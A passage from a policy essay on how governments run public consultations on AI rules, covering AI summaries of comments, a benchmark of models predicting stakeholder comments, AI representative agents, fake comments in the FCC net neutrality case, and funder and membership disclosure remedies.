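| Afterwards | A report that mentioned the consultation but not what people said | A response that linked concerns to planned measures | A final plan six days later, with the same structure as the draft |

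None of the three governments made much effort to reach people who don't follow AI policy. The American agency asked 52 questions, and *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) found that most respondents answered only one or two. Few consumers took part. In Colombia, one respondent had trouble finding the draft plan. Australia did more, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and several smaller meetings, but it did not publish attendees' names.

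The governments also recorded different things about respondents. Colombia's form asked about sex, ethnicity and disability, which could show whether some groups were missing. But the form's design made it hard to tell whether someone was writing for an organisation. In the American consultation, 81 of the 241 individuals were anonymous, though some gave a profession such as "artist".

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group after commenters asked for specialist oversight. The Australian government's response also cited particular submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that it had included relevant contributions in the final plan, but it did not mark the changes, so commenters could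 not see whether their comments had made a difference.

### Software that reads comments

British officials read the responses on copyright and AI themselves, but the Canadian government used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to read the responses to its October 2025 consultation on a national AI strategy and identify common themes. The consultation drew 64,600 responses to 26 questions, and the government said using the models cut many months of work to weeks.

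In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist compared the government's summary with 32 papers by its 28 expert advisers and argued that the summary hid their disagreements. Some experts, for example, wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. The summary presented trust in AI as an agreed aim without mentioning these trade-offs. It also left out the experts' sharper criticisms of the government, such as that procurement was slow and funding decisions were delayed.

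Geist used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the papers, so he was partly comparing one AI summary with another. His comparison also can't show whether the government's models or the officials who edited their output softened the experts' advice. But the government published the 32 papers, so anyone who doubts Geist can read them. It did not publish the public's responses, so if a union and a trade association disagreed there, readers have only the government's account of the dispute.

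At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to *DOCKET*. AI summaries could make it harder to check whom a group represents. If a summary lists "small businesses" as opposing a rule, an official may not learn whether 500 owners wrote separately or one association wrote for them.

### Software that writes comments

*DOCKET* also tested whether language models could predict what different groups would say about a rule. It first collected 42.3 million comments on rules from 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. Software then divided the rules into provisions and the comments into claims, and matched each claim to the provision it concerned.

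In a test called DOCKETBench, researchers selected 558 dockets and asked five models how each proposed rule should change. Another model compared the answers with real comments. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a claim a person had made about the same rule.

The researchers measured how often a model and a person agreed when both addressed the same point. Four of the five models agreed most with government commenters, and the fifth, GPT-5, agreed most with industry. Four of the five agreed least with unions. GPT-5 agreed with 68% of industry's claims and 61% of unions' claims, a fairly small gap. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, agreed with 47% of government's claims and 26% of unions' claims.

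The models' style of argument helps to explain this. GPT-5 mini, for instance, made procedural points in 60% of its claims, compared with 16% for people. It opposed a proposal outright in only 5% of its claims, against 30% for people, and rarely drew on personal experience. About three-quarters of unions' claims concerned safety, but only 6% of the models' claims did. Telling a model to write as a union changed its stance more than its subject matter.

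Human commenters also agreed with unions less than with other groups, so the models exaggerated a real difference. All five models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test covered writing comments, not summarising them, so it doesn't show that Canada's summary was biased. But it gives a union a reason to check an AI draft carefully, because the draft may sound like a union's letter and still leave out what its members would have said about safety.

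In another experiment, described in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 people to help divide a budget between AI safety priorities. In one version, an AI representative interviewed each participant and then argued for that person's preferences in a discussion with other AI agents. People preferred this to giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone, but most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves.

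In separate tests with simulated people, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. Their influence also depended on which model was used. If governments adopted a system of such agents, an organisation could teach its supporters which instructions work best, much as it now gives them a template letter. People without that advice would be represented by less influential agents.

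### Comments under false names

The best-documented case of false comments concerned internet access rather than AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, many using real people's names without their consent. One college student had submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

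Agencies handle complaints about comments filed under a false name differently. Under the Labor Department's guidance, staff remove the name and treat the comment as anonymous. If the EPA can't confirm a complaint, it asks the person who complained to file a second comment disowning the first, and keeps both.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that agencies let people ask for the removal of comments sent in their names, even after the comment deadline. It also advised agencies to label comments they know software wrote and to disclose when they rely on one. It said agencies may post a single example of identical letters from a mass campaign but should count every copy.

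Advocacy groups worried that such advice would lead officials to treat genuine campaigns as a nuisance. In Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, they argued that agencies must not treat real comments from the public like fraudulent ones. ACUS said it did not consider wide participation a problem, and it took no position on how much weight the number of comments should carry.

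Its advice deals with people who never wrote a comment, but not with associations that write under their own names and exaggerate their support. Such exaggeration is probably both more common in AI consultations and harder to detect.

### What would each remedy have exposed?

Governments could ask groups for more information or find out for themselves what affected people think. The table applies six possible measures to disputes over AI.

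| Measure | What it would have exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Name major funders | Apple's share of the App Association's income, and OpenAI's funding of the child-safety coalition in California | The split over chip exports at ITI, the technology trade association |
| List members | Whether Anthropic still belonged to TechNet when TechNet criticised SB 53 | What any member thought of the letter |
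| State how the group adopted its position | Whether the App Association's members approved its views on copyright | Whether those who approved a whole package liked each part |
| Record dissent | Anthropic's objection to ITI's letter on chip exports | Members who disagreed but kept quiet |
| Pay people to take part | What rejected job applicants wanted from Colorado's rules | Who funds the organisations that also took part |
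| Survey a random sample | Whether most small firms in New York wanted the changes that the U.S. Chamber requested | Whether those changes would have helped the firms |

Naming funders would have revealed the most about groups that seemed independent. Naming only those above the EU's threshold of 10% of a group's budget would have identified Apple and OpenAI but not a parent who gives $50. US House witnesses already have to disclose certain public funding on a form, which Congress could extend to cover large private donors.

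American federal appeals courts make a narrower check, on who helped to write or pay for an outside group's brief. The group must normally state whether a party to the case did either, and must name anyone else who paid, except its own members and lawyers. Ordinary dues don't count, so a company in the case could supply much of an association's income without appearing in the statement. In 2024 an advisory committee proposed that groups also disclose when a party had supplied at least a quarter of their revenue.

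Donor privacy is the most serious objection to wider disclosure. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, did not have to give Alabama its membership list, because members whose names became public had faced threats and lost jobs. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state in confidence, finding that the state had collected far more names than its investigations needed. A rule that made every commenter's funders public would probably face a similar challenge.

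An agency could avoid much of this problem if its comment form asked whether any one source supplies more than 10% of a group's income, but let the group decline to answer. A charity whose donors had received threats could leave the question blank. The agency would still have to answer the charity's arguments, but could give less weight to its claim to speak for other people.

Questions about members, votes and dissent raise fewer privacy concerns, because a group can answer them with numbers. The National Federation of Independent Business, which ballots its members, could easily add the result to a letter. An association that had asked nobody would have to say so or leave the question visibly unanswered. Some associations may improve their procedures without being required to. The Good Lobby (2025), a European non-profit, has started a project called REBASE to identify good practice in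 how trade associations govern themselves.

Asking these questions would not bring in people who have no organisation, but funding can help. In 1975 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission pay some participants in its rulemakings who could not otherwise afford to take part, though it later repealed the programme. California's utilities regulator still pays consumer representatives whose work contributes substantially to a decision. A group can qualify by showing that its bylaws authorise it to represent residential customers. The test is modest because groups write their own bylaws, but it gives officials a reason to look at a group's mandate.

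Colorado could have paid 50 rejected job applicants $200 each to spend an evening discussing its draft rules, which would have cost $10,000 plus staff time. But if advocacy groups or employers supplied the names, the applicants might repeat what those organisations had already written.

Random selection avoids that problem. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen small firms has a margin of error of about three percentage points, whatever the size of the Chamber's membership. Officials could also brief a smaller random group and let its members question employers and unions before answering. The members would then understand the rule better than most of the public, but this might also mean their final views were no longer typical.

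Random sampling also has practical limits. No public list of rejected job applicants exists, so officials would need employers' help to find them. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people the same questions, and approval can take months. The agency does not need this approval to publish a notice inviting comments from everyone.
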